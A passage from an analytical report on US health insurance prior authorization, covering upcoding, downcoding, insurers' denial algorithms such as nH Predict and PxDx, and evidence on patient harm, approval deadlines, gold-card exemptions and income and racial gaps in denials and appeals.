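The evidence that AI was responsible is weaker. The rise coincided with hospitals' adoption of AI, and the insurers studied hospitals that had publicly disclosed using it, but nobody has traced the codes to the software. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports the same analysts' estimate that AI-enabled coding added $2.3 billion to spending over three years, along with a provider expert's objection that the added spending reflects more accurate records.

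Hospitals say their patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and easier cases have moved to outpatient clinics. The AHA cites a 5% rise since 2019 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But the index is calculated from the disputed billing categories, so upcoding would raise it too. Hospitals were also raising coding intensity before AI scribes existed. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a 2026 review, cites research on five states that attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the most expensive category of hospital stays to coding, at a cost of $14.6 billion in 2019.

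### Downcoding

Some insurers have responded by paying claims at a lower level than the doctor billed. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically cutting many claims at the top two levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. The AHA complains that insurers often make such cuts without reading the records and frequently reverse them when a hospital appeals.

Suppose a Level 4 visit pays $130 and a Level 5 visit pays $180. After automatic downcoding, a doctor who billed a Level 4 visit as Level 5 gets $130, the right amount. A doctor whose visit really was Level 5 also gets $130, which is $50 too little. If an appeal takes $25 of staff time and succeeds 80% of the time, it gains $15 on average, so a busy practice may not appeal. Automatic downcoding therefore costs honest doctors the most and gives them a reason to exaggerate.

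PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) warns that downcoding could also reduce revenue for providers that have no AI tools and so gained nothing from scribes. These providers tend to be small, rural or independent. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their downcoding policies after doctors protested, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

### Denials of care after a hospital stay

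Insurers can save far more by refusing to cover a service than by cutting the price of a visit. Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and need weeks in a nursing facility or rehabilitation hospital. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the most detailed account of how insurers handle requests for this care. It is based on 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members.

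UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. In 2021 it tested a model meant to speed up authorizations. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the model made reviews faster but increased denials, and the increase was due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved it the next month.

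The documents also show insurers shaping the record. Humana changed its reviewers' decision templates, and one of its medical directors called some of the changes "important for denial purposes" because they would help a denial survive an appeal. A UnitedHealth subsidiary told its call staff not to help providers with the questions it used to collect information for decisions. Insurers have a respectable reason for this, since a provider who knows the right answers can give them whether or not they are true. But withholding help also makes it harder to submit a good request for a patient who qualifies.

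CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient facilities saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It tested a model built to maximise approvals and found that the model could reduce profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny. By 2022 CVS had shelved a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

None of this establishes that software caused the denials. CVS used AI to cut spending on nursing facilities, yet its denial rate for post-hospital care stayed fairly stable. The staff couldn't tell how far Humana used automation to refuse requests, but they considered the pattern troubling whether people or software had made the decisions. The pattern has also continued. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office in mid-2026, cites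 government inspectors who found that Humana was denying 13.5% of requests for nursing facilities by June 2024, up from 6.3% in 2022.

### nH Predict, PxDx and the insurers' reply

nH Predict, a program owned by a UnitedHealth subsidiary, is one of the two main examples of AI denying care. It predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with similar past patients. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. Patients' families sued that year, alleging that UnitedHealth had let the program override doctors. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. Those claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

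Cigna's PxDx is a simpler program that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or procedure, and sends mismatches to a doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna replied that PxDx is a sorting tool, not AI, and runs only after patients have been treated. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx go ahead. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* reported late that year that UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana were all still facing suits over denials by algorithm. At that point no court had decided whether either program had wrongly denied anyone care.

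A UnitedHealth spokesman told Healthcare Brew that the company doesn't use AI for "adverse coverage decisions", and Cigna said it doesn't use AI to deny claims. Both statements could be accurate even if software picks the cases for review, summarises the file and predicts the length of stay, which may leave the doctor who signs the refusal with little to decide.

Outside researchers don't have the data to settle the matter. In the January 2026 *Health Affairs* study of AI in utilization review, Michelle Mello of Stanford and three colleagues wrote that nobody had compared denial rates, or wrongful denial rates, with and without AI. It would help most to know how long human reviewers spend on files they end up denying, but insurers haven't disclosed this, according to Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

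### What the Stanford researchers expect and fear

The study discusses 21 predictive and generative tools that insurers and providers can buy. It is closer to a survey of what the tools do than to the evaluation BenefitsPRO (2026) calls it, and it doesn't measure how often the tools are right. The researchers also drew on their own ethical reviews of tools at Stanford's hospitals.

The study's data on insurers' use of AI come from the 2024 National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey behind KFF's 84% figure, which covers use for any operational purpose. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues' (2026) summary of the study, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, gives narrower figures: 56% of insurers used AI somewhere in utilization management, 44% for deciding claims and 37% for prior authorization.

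The researchers see benefits in using AI. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023, so software that immediately approved the obvious ones would spare most patients a wait. It could also help clinic staff, who often have no medical training, send complete requests, and it could draft appeals. According to PHTI, doctors and patients appeal only 12% of Advantage denials but win 82% of those appeals, which suggests that many wrongful denials stand because nobody has time to appeal them.

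Most of the concerns are about the people who use and oversee the software. A reviewer who reads an AI summary first may accept its answer, especially if her employer wants quick decisions. Some of the Stanford staff who prepared requests knew little about how generative AI goes wrong. The software itself can also lack important information. A program that predicts when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital seldom has data on whether anyone is at home to help her, and it gives no reasons that she could dispute. Oversight is often too limited to catch such errors, and one large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools.

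The flaw most relevant to gaming is in software that recommends which denials a hospital should appeal. It learns from each insurer's past behavior, so if an insurer has always refused to reverse denials of a certain treatment, the software will recommend against appealing them. The insurer then saves money because of its past refusals. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group considered a similar use of AI for the insurer, to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

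Mello and colleagues want insurers and hospitals to vet AI tools before buying them, check them afterwards for bias and invented facts, and train the staff who use them. They also want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used and the results. Their most demanding proposal would have insurers attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals and that a professional assesses harder cases without an AI summary. Insurers would then lose much of the time the software saves, and the attestation would be hard to verify without data on how long reviewers spend on each file.

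### Cheaper requests, and more of them

PHTI brought together insurers, hospitals, developers, investors and federal officials in January 2026 to discuss whether AI was cutting the cost of this paperwork. It concluded in its report that AI may save work for each organisation but has not lowered the system's overall cost. Participants described "bot wars", in which a hospital's software and an insurer's software exchange messages about a single request. One provider complained that bots never stop asking questions, so the review queue keeps growing.

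One round of prior authorization costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or around $70 together. If AI halves that to $35, total spending falls only if there are fewer than twice as many rounds. Three rounds instead of one would cost $105, excluding the cost of the software. Neither side can safely stop using AI first, because a hospital that gives up its software loses payments to an insurer that keeps its own, and an insurer faces the same risk.

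PHTI's conclusion rests on what people said at a private workshop, and nobody has measured the total. In response to the report, an insurers' trade group said health plans were using AI responsibly to improve care and reduce costs. Some of the extra appeals may also be useful. Insurers and vendors such as those in WISeR gain from wrongful refusals only while few doctors challenge them, so easier appeals could make those refusals unprofitable.

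A shared tool might avoid the contest. A UnitedHealth subsidiary automated drug authorizations in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic and reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. But the company was reporting on its own product, and drugs are an easier case than medical procedures, where the rules vary widely between insurers. Four large insurers together require authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, and only 3% of those codes are on all four lists.

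### Gaming a licence

Prohibitions also depend on records and descriptions, so a government that switched to them would still face some of this gaming. Illinois's ban on AI therapy doesn't cover self-help apps, which gives a developer a reason to call its product self-help. Texas lets insurers use AI for "administrative support" but not to refuse care, so an insurer might try to classify a program that drafts refusal letters as administrative support. KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) notes that Nebraska forbids insurers to base a denial solely on AI output. An insurer could comply by adding one other item to the file. If a law covered only "artificial intelligence", Cigna could argue that PxDx fell outside it. California's law avoids that argument by also naming algorithms and other software tools.

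Companies can cheat on a licensing test too, as the records vendor eClinicalWorks allegedly did on its certification. A licensing agency can't spot dishonest answers on a form any more easily than cyber insurers could on their questionnaires.

Upcoding differs from avoiding a licence because it can be repeated with every patient. A developer that persuades a regulator it needs no licence does so once for each product, whereas a hospital can gain a little on each of 100,000 bills and use software to look for the gain on all of them. A licensing decision is also usually a yes or no, so a developer gains less by making a good application look slightly better. The escalation between the two sides is also peculiar to payment rules, because an insurer keeps the money it refuses to pay and so has its own reason to distort the record, while a licensing agency earns nothing by rejecting a product.

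Successfully gaming a licence, though, can do more damage than gaming a payment rule. An upcoded visit wastes money, but an AI scan reader that got its licence through a rigged test could miss tumours at every hospital that bought it.

### What audits and new formulas achieve

Medicare's standard response to upcoding is to cut every Advantage plan's risk scores by the same percentage. The cut has been 5.9% since 2018, the smallest the law allows. The table applies it to a member whose correct payment is $12,000, using Geruso and Layton's range for score inflation.

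| How far the plan inflates scores | Payment before the cut | Payment after the cut | Difference from $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $12,000 | $11,292 | −$708 |
| 6% | $12,720 | $11,970 | −$30 |
| 16% | $13,920 | $13,099 | +$1,099 |

The cut saves Medicare money, but a plan still earns more by inflating its scores. An honest plan loses money, as an honest doctor does under automatic downcoding. Geruso told UT News that Medicare should instead give less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. In 2024, Medicare began phasing in a formula that no longer counts some of them. But according to the 2026 letter from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, its latest rules for Advantage plans dropped further proposals to curb overpayments.

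A new payment formula can also replace one kind of gaming with another. Medicare used to pay nursing facilities largely by the amount of therapy they gave, which encouraged them to give too much. In 2019 it began paying according to how complex each patient's condition was. Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues (2024) note in *Too Sick to be True?* that this weakened the incentive for excessive care but may have created one to exaggerate patients' illnesses. The 2026 review of hospital payment found a similar trade-off in other countries. When China introduced fixed payments per stay, unnecessary procedures to open heart arteries immediately fell by almost 10%, but paying by diagnosis also rewards upcoding in American hospitals.

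Audits can catch false records, as the maternity cases showed, and the commission-paid auditors Shi studied changed which patients hospitals admitted. But penalties may be too small to deter the largest insurers. In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle federal allegations that included upcoding. That amount is about 0.3% of the estimated overpayments to all Medicare Advantage plans in one year.

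PHTI's participants generally favoured changing prices. Payers could lower the fee for complex visits at practices whose coding levels jump. This would spare practices that never used a scribe, but it would penalise a clinic that had underbilled for years and had just started keeping proper notes.

To tell that clinic from one that exaggerates, an auditor needs to know what happened during the visit, which a scribe records. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Auditors would have to act quickly, because the health network in Aslim and colleagues' study keeps its recordings for only 30 days.

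## Delays and harm to patients

In December 2025, the AMA surveyed 1,000 practising physicians about prior authorization. The AMA reports that 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care, such as a hospital stay, permanent impairment or death. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 20% said it had led to a hospital stay. Almost all (95%) said it delays necessary care. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*, 79% said it at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment.

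The AMA, which campaigns against prior authorization, surveys doctors about it. For the 2020 edition, the AMA (2021) surveyed only physicians who complete authorizations. These doctors can tell that a patient waited, but they can less easily tell whether she would have been hospitalized anyway, and they are unlikely to notice when a refusal spares someone a useless operation. Their impressions can also differ from insurers' records. About a third said that payers often or always deny their requests, although Medicare Advantage plans approve more than nine in ten. Other insurers may refuse more often, but doctors probably also remember refusals better than approvals.

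The 26% is a share of doctors, so it doesn't measure the risk to a patient. The surveyed doctors complete an average of 40 requests a week, or about 2,000 a year. If their answers cover ten years of practice and serious events occur at random, 26% of doctors would have seen at least one event at a rate of one per 66,000 requests. If the answers cover only one year, the rate would be ten times higher. At these two rates, the nearly 53 million decisions that Medicare Advantage plans made in 2024 would have led to about 800 or 8,000 serious events. The survey is good evidence that delays are common and that some patients come to harm, but it doesn't show how many patients are harmed.

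*Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) describes a survey in which most people who faced a delay or denial said they abandoned the care. Whether their health suffered depends on whether the care would have helped them.

### Antipsychotics in Maine

To measure harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without the review. A rule that starts for everyone on the same day helps, because the payer isn't choosing which patients to refuse. In July 2003, Maine introduced such a rule in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before starting a patient on certain newer antipsychotics or anticonvulsants, a doctor had to get approval or show that a preferred drug had failed. Neighbouring New Hampshire had no such rule, so it could serve as a comparison.

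Researchers compared patients in Maine and New Hampshire. Maine patients with schizophrenia were 29% more likely to stop or interrupt their treatment under the policy, according to Harvard Medical School, and the state saved little or nothing. *Effects of Prior Authorization on Medication Discontinuation Among Medicaid Beneficiaries* repeated the comparison for bipolar disorder. It followed 946 people who began treatment in Maine under the rule and 1,014 who had begun a year earlier, along with 133 in each period in New Hampshire. After the first 30 days, Maine patients stopped all their bipolar drugs at 2.28 times the rate expected without the rule, but they didn't switch drugs more often than before. Much of the state's saving, about $27 per patient over eight months, may therefore have come from people who stopped treatment.

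Sicker patients are an unlikely explanation, since the rule applied to everyone and the analysis adjusted for earlier hospital stays. The small comparison group is a bigger worry. By day 250, the share of patients who had stopped treatment was 10 percentage points higher than the year before in Maine and 6 points lower in New Hampshire. More than a third of the 16-point gap therefore comes from an improvement among a few people in New Hampshire. The data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 15% to more than fourfold in the rate of stopping treatment.

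Neither result measures health directly, though stopping these drugs is dangerous. Without antipsychotics, about 80% of people with schizophrenia have a serious recurrence within a year. Eli Lilly, which sold olanzapine, one of the restricted drugs, paid for part of the schizophrenia study and employed two of its authors. Maine dropped the rule for antipsychotics after eight months.

*Open Access to Antipsychotics in State Medicaid Programs* (Patel, Baser and colleagues, 2025), a later study, compared hospital stays in Michigan, which doesn't restrict these drugs, with those in five states that do. In Illinois, 23.6% of patients with serious mental illness were hospitalized for it, against 8.8% of similar patients in Michigan. Drug rules alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. States also differ in their clinics, hospital beds and admission practices, and the study didn't compare the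 same states before and after a rule change. Some of its authors worked for Otsuka, which sells antipsychotics. The Maine studies deserve more weight, even though they measured treatment rather than hospital stays.

### Rejected claims for PCSK9 drugs

PCSK9 inhibitors are injected drugs that sharply lower cholesterol. They went on sale in 2015 at a list price of about $14,000 a year, and payers rejected most early prescriptions. *Effect of Access to Prescribed PCSK9 Inhibitors on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Myers, Farboodi and colleagues, 2019) followed 139,036 patients with a prescription. Payers rejected the claims of 61%, another 15% had approval but never collected the drug, and 24% received it for at least 168 days within a year.

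The researchers matched 32,639 rejected patients with an equal number of treated patients on age, sex, income, earlier heart trouble and other characteristics. Over the next year or so, the rejected patients had 4.08 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 3.49 for the treated patients. After further adjustment, the rejected group's risk was 10% higher, with a plausible range of 1% to 19%.

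Randomised trials had already shown that the drugs prevent such events, so it is reasonable to think some rejections led to heart attacks. The 10% figure is less reliable. The researchers had no cholesterol readings and didn't know why payers had rejected each claim, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The definition of treatment also excluded some of the worst cases from the treated group, because a patient who had a heart attack in the second month and then died or gave up the drug could not reach 168 days. The gap grew to 16% when the researchers required 338 days of treatment. That could mean longer treatment protects people better, but the stricter requirement also excludes more of the bad cases.

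The study's funder is a foundation that campaigns for patients with inherited high cholesterol and receives money from drug companies. Myers and colleagues disclose this and list most of the study's weaknesses.

Even if rejection caused the whole gap, the payer would have had to treat about 170 people for a year to prevent one event, at a cost of about $2.4 million at the original list price. A refusal can therefore harm patients and still be defensible when the budget is limited. The case for refusal weakened when manufacturers later cut the price by more than half.

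### Buprenorphine, with and without approval

Buprenorphine treats opioid addiction and substantially reduces the risk of death, but only while people keep taking it. *State Prior Authorization Prohibitions and Buprenorphine Retention Among Privately Insured Patients* cites estimates that 22% to 47% of patients who start the drug are still on it after 180 days. If a pharmacist has to turn a patient away because the prescription lacks prior authorization, the patient may not return.

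*Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* (Mark, Parish and Zarkin, 2020) studied Medicare drug plans that added or dropped a prior authorization requirement for buprenorphine-naloxone between 2012 and 2017. In plans that dropped the requirement, new prescriptions rose by about 28% and total prescriptions more than doubled. In plans that added it, new prescriptions fell by about 15% and total prescriptions by about 60%, and this opposite effect makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

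The study also links dropping the requirement to 24% fewer hospital admissions, but the researchers didn't observe that fall directly. They multiplied two estimates:

1. Dropping the requirement added about 18 prescriptions per plan per year.
2. Each additional prescription went with about 0.3 fewer admissions.

Multiplying these figures gives between five and six fewer admissions per plan per year. The second estimate is the weak one, because people who keep filling prescriptions may have steadier lives than people who don't, and might go into hospital less often even without the drug.

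Removing prior authorization for buprenorphine had less success in Medicaid programmes. *Removal of Medicaid Prior Authorization Requirements and Buprenorphine Treatment* (Christine, Larochelle and colleagues, 2023) compared six states that dropped the requirement with 17 that kept it. Prescriptions fell by an estimated 1.4%, with a plausible range from a 31% fall to a 41% rise, which rules out the doubling seen in Medicare plans but not a useful increase. Prescriptions did rise by about 40% in states where doctors had previously prescribed little of the drug. *Buprenorphine Use Trends Following Removal of Prior Authorization Policies* (Keshwani, Maguire and colleagues, 2022) found an increase in Illinois but not in California.

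Differences between states could hide an effect, since the states that dropped the rule already prescribed far more buprenorphine. Removing the paperwork also does little for patients who can't find a prescriber. Doctors then needed a special federal waiver to prescribe the drug for addiction, and fewer than 4% of eligible clinicians prescribed it.

### Cancer care

*Patient Perspectives on Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* cites a survey of 730 radiation oncologists in which 92% reported delays and 30% reported harm to patients. Like the AMA's figures, these are percentages of doctors rather than patients.

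*Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* (Shin, Chino and colleagues, 2024) examined 206 denials at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Insurers reversed most of them on appeal. In other cases, the hospital had to lower the dose or use a technique that aims the radiation less precisely. The study had no comparison group and didn't establish whether more cancers returned. A large cancer centre has staff to write appeals, so patients at small clinics may do worse.

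Other research has measured the effects of treatment delays, whatever their cause. *Mortality Due to Cancer Treatment Delay* (Hanna and colleagues, 2020) pooled earlier studies and estimated that each four-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by about 8%. *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* (Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in lung cancer. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first, which can make waiting look safer than it is. Waiting can also look more harmful than it is if patients wait longer because they are too frail for surgery.

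Most prior authorization delays are probably shorter than those in this research. The shortest delay in *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* is four weeks, while a Medicare Advantage plan now has one week to make an ordinary decision. If the risk of death rises steadily with delay, waiting an extra week for breast surgery would raise it by about 2%. Among patients with a 10% risk of dying, that is one extra death for every 500 delayed. A study of 206 denials could easily miss an effect of that size, but it would matter across a whole country.

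### Refusals that protect patients

In the early 1990s, many American insurers refused to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for breast cancer, because they considered it experimental. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against the insurer Health Net, which had refused to cover the treatment for a patient, Nelene Fox. Other insurers began to cover it, some states required them to, and tens of thousands of women had the treatment. Randomised trials later found that women who had it lived no longer than women who had standard chemotherapy, and had much worse side effects.

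In this case, the threat of liability led insurers to pay for a treatment they had refused to cover, and later evidence supported their refusal. If they had paid only for women who joined a trial, as in coverage with evidence development, fewer women would have received a harmful treatment and doctors would have learned sooner whether it worked.

Prior authorization can also reduce risky prescribing. In 2012, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts began requiring approval for many new opioid painkiller prescriptions. *Declines in Opioid Prescribing After a Private Insurer Policy Change* (García and colleagues, 2016) reports that the monthly prescribing rate fell by almost 15% over three years, from 34 to 29 per 1,000 members. The study had no comparison group, and doctors elsewhere were becoming more cautious at the time.

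*Medicaid Prior Authorization and Opioid Medication Abuse and Overdose* (Cochran and colleagues, 2017) compared Medicaid plans in Pennsylvania. Members of plans that required approval for more opioids had about 11% less opioid abuse than members of plans that required none. Overdoses were clearly lower only in the plan with fewer restrictions, which is hard to explain if the restrictions were responsible. Members of different plans may also have differed in ways the records didn't capture. The evidence that review prevents harm therefore has much the same weaknesses as the evidence that it causes harm.

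Some studies have found savings without harm. Tennessee's Medicaid programme began requiring approval for brand-name anti-inflammatory painkillers in 1989. According to a 1995 study by Smalley and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, spending on this class of drugs fell by 53% over two years, and spending on other medical care didn't rise. Patients could take a cheap generic that worked about as well. Medicare's ambulance rule similarly left patients with another way to reach dialysis. Antipsychotics are different because patients vary greatly in which drug helps them, and those who do badly on the preferred one may stop treatment.

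### Denials that broke Medicare's own rules

An auditor can avoid measuring health by checking whether the payer followed its own rules. In April 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published such an audit of Medicare Advantage. The office's doctors and coding experts reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the payment denials were for claims that met both Medicare's coverage rules and the plan's billing rules.

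Some plans applied stricter criteria than traditional Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for documents when the file already contained enough to approve the request. A 2024 rule requiring plans to use traditional Medicare's criteria should have reduced the first kind of error.

If a plan denies 7% of requests and 13% of its denials are wrong, it wrongly refuses about 9 requests in every 1,000. At nearly 53 million decisions a year, that would be about 480,000 wrongful refusals. This is a rough figure, because it applies an error rate from one week in 2019 to every plan today. The audit is still better evidence than the doctors' survey, because independent reviewers read a random sample of files. But it didn't track what happened to the patients, and it couldn't count patients whose doctors never requested approval.

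In 2023 the inspector general reported that private plans running Medicaid benefits for states had denied one request in eight in 2019, more than twice the rate in Medicare Advantage. Twelve of the 115 plans had denied more than a quarter of requests. The inspector general didn't check whether the denials were correct, and most states didn't routinely check either.

### Shorter deadlines

The seven-day and 72-hour limits that took effect in January 2026 cover Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the public insurance programme for children, but not drugs or most job-based insurance. Plans must also publish their approval rates and average decision times. The first full-year figures under the new limits are due by the end of March 2027, so nobody can yet say how well plans are complying.

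The limits address only part of the delay. Suppose a clinic takes three days to prepare a request, the plan refuses it on the last permitted day, and an ordinary appeal takes 30 days. The patient would have waited 47 days under the old 14-day limit and waits 40 under the new seven-day one. The clock starts only when the request arrives, so the limits did little for doctors who struggled with WISeR's portals in its first weeks. If a Medicare Advantage plan misses the deadline, the patient can appeal as if the plan had refused, but the request isn't automatically approved. A shorter limit could increase refusals if reviewers deny incomplete requests that they would once have held for another week.

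Medicaid patients in Maine stopped treatment even though federal law already required Medicaid programmes to answer drug requests within 24 hours. A deadline can't help if the doctor never sends a request, or if the payer requires the patient to try another drug first.

### What insurers have promised

In June 2025, about 60 insurers pledged to reform prior authorization. They promised to require it for fewer services by January 2026 and to standardise electronic requests by January 2027. They also said clinicians would review every denial based on medical necessity. Henry says in *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* that this last commitment applied from the start.

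By December 2025, only 24% of the doctors in the AMA survey agreed that properly qualified clinicians were reviewing those denials. A doctor may not know who reviewed a denial, so the figure partly measures trust. Doctors who had spoken to a plan's reviewer are in a better position to judge, and just 16% of them said that person often or always had the right qualifications. The AMA ran the survey before the January deadline, so it can't show whether insurers kept their promise to review fewer services.

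*Physicians aren't buying payers' prior auth promise*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that a UnitedHealthcare executive said in April 2026 that the company had already cut prior authorization requirements in its commercial plans by 20% and aimed to cut another 30%. But the number of requirements is a poor measure of relief. If 100 services need approval and ten of them generate 80% of the requests, an insurer could drop half of its list and still review at least 80% of what it did before. Also in April, about 50 insurers agreed to standardise electronic requests for most services.

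Doctors have reason to be sceptical, because insurers signed a similar statement in 2018 that promised, among other things, to review fewer requests from doctors with good records. Henry reports that seven years later only 5% of doctors had contracts with plans that offered such exemptions.

### Gold cards in Texas

A 2021 Texas law requires state-regulated insurers to grant these exemptions. A doctor earns a "gold card" for a particular service if she made at least five requests for it over six months and the insurer approved at least 90% of them. About 3% of doctors qualified, according to early figures from the Texas Department of Insurance.

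The minimum of five requests in six months helps explain why so few doctors qualified. A doctor who orders the same scan 40 times a year for patients spread evenly across eight insurers sends each insurer two or three requests in six months. She can't qualify with any of them, even if they approve every request. In 2025 Texas lengthened the period to a year, which would bring her to five requests per insurer.

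Five requests are also too few to judge a doctor fairly, because a single refusal lowers her approval rate to 80%. The table gives the chance of reaching 90%, assuming each request has the same chance of approval.

| Chance that the insurer approves each request | Chance of qualifying with 5 requests | With 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 68% |
| 95% | 77% | 92% |

If doctors are judged on five requests, almost a quarter of those with a 95% approval rate would miss the exemption by chance, while a third of those with an 80% rate would get it. A minimum of 20 requests would separate the two groups better but leave even fewer doctors eligible. Texas could avoid this trade-off by pooling a doctor's requests across insurers, but insurers have different criteria and would have to share their records.

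Gold cards save the most paperwork where insurers already approve nearly everything. The patients most likely to be wrongly refused may have doctors who treat unusual cases, and those doctors will find it hardest to reach the 90% approval rate that a gold card requires.

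## Who loses access

Suppose a health plan refuses the same scan to two members. One has a salaried job, an hour free for a phone call, and a doctor whose hospital employs people to write appeals. The other loses pay when she leaves her shift to make a call, and her doctor does his own paperwork after hours. The plan has treated them alike, but the first is more likely to get the scan. A uniform payment rule can also lead doctors to turn some patients away, and can cause new AI tools to go mainly to hospitals that already have money.

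### What happens to 1,000 denials

Medicare Advantage plans decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part, KFF reports. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the plans reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. The table applies these rates to 1,000 denials and adds traditional Medicare's figures for 2022, the latest year with comparable data on appeals.

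| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never appealed | 885 | 936 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 | 46 |
| Appealed and reversed, at least in part | 93 | 18 |

We can't conclude from the appeals that about four-fifths of the 885 unappealed denials, or 714, were also wrong. People choose which denials to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to win. A doctor may also win by sending a document that was missing from the first request, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the plan made a mistake. Traditional Medicare reversed only 29% of appealed denials, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on which services need approval and who appeals.

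The inspector general's audit is a better guide because it sampled denials at random. It found that 13% were wrong, or 130 in 1,000. If that 2019 rate still holds, appeals correct at most 93 of those 130, leaving at least 37 wrongful denials uncorrected in every 1,000, or about 150,000 a year. Medicare could get a firmer figure by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

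A patient's chances of approval also depend on her insurer. Centene refused 12.3% of requests but reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. At Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, appeals succeeded about half the time.

### Whom insurers refuse, and who fights back

KFF's data don't include patients' income or race. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) studied 1.5 million privately insured patients who received services such as cancer screening, which American law generally requires insurers to cover in full. Insurers refused 2.11% of claims for patients with household incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% for those with household incomes of $100,000 or more. The refusal rate was 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.

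Some of the gap came from differences in where patients lived, which insurer they had and which services they used. After adjusting for these, the researchers found that the poorest group still had 43% higher odds of a denial than the richest, while the gap by education disappeared. These services rarely need prior authorization, so the study mostly measures disputes over coverage and billing codes after the visit. Doctors resubmitted only about a third of the denied claims.

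Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, surveyed 1,340 adults for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) and reached a different conclusion about who faces denials. She told the Center for Health Journalism in *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) that she had found only modest differences between groups. She attributes this to wealthier people getting more care, some of it of little value, which gives insurers more to refuse. Both results can be true. Someone who uses ten services a year, each with a 1% chance of denial, has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, and so does someone who uses five services, each with a 2% chance.

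Yaver found larger differences in whether people appealed a denial. A person earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than one earning $100,000, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*. People in worse health and Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win their appeals.

Michal Horný and colleagues examined 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports that low-income patients and their doctors contested fewer denials and won less often when they did. The difference in success was small. Periop Leader (2025) puts the reversal rate at about 48% for low-income households and 52% for those earning more than $100,000, and the average saving at $136.

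Giving up can be sensible when so little money is at stake. An even chance of saving $136 is worth $68. A worker who earns $20 an hour and misses four hours of work to pursue the claim loses $80 in pay, while someone who can call from her desk loses none. Horný suspects that job flexibility explains part of the gap, and wants insurers to accept challenges through an online form at any hour.

In Horný's data, patients from racial minorities also contested fewer denials than white patients, but won more often. They may have challenged only the most obvious mistakes. If so, their higher success rate suggests they let other winnable cases go, and a regulator who looked only at success rates would think the system favoured them.

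Horný found no link between education and contesting a claim, but Duffy, Frasco and Trish (2024), in *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, found that less educated people were less likely to contact a billing office about a bill they disputed or couldn't afford. Horný couldn't see whether the patient or the doctor had contested each claim, and the patient's education matters less when a hospital's billing department contests it.

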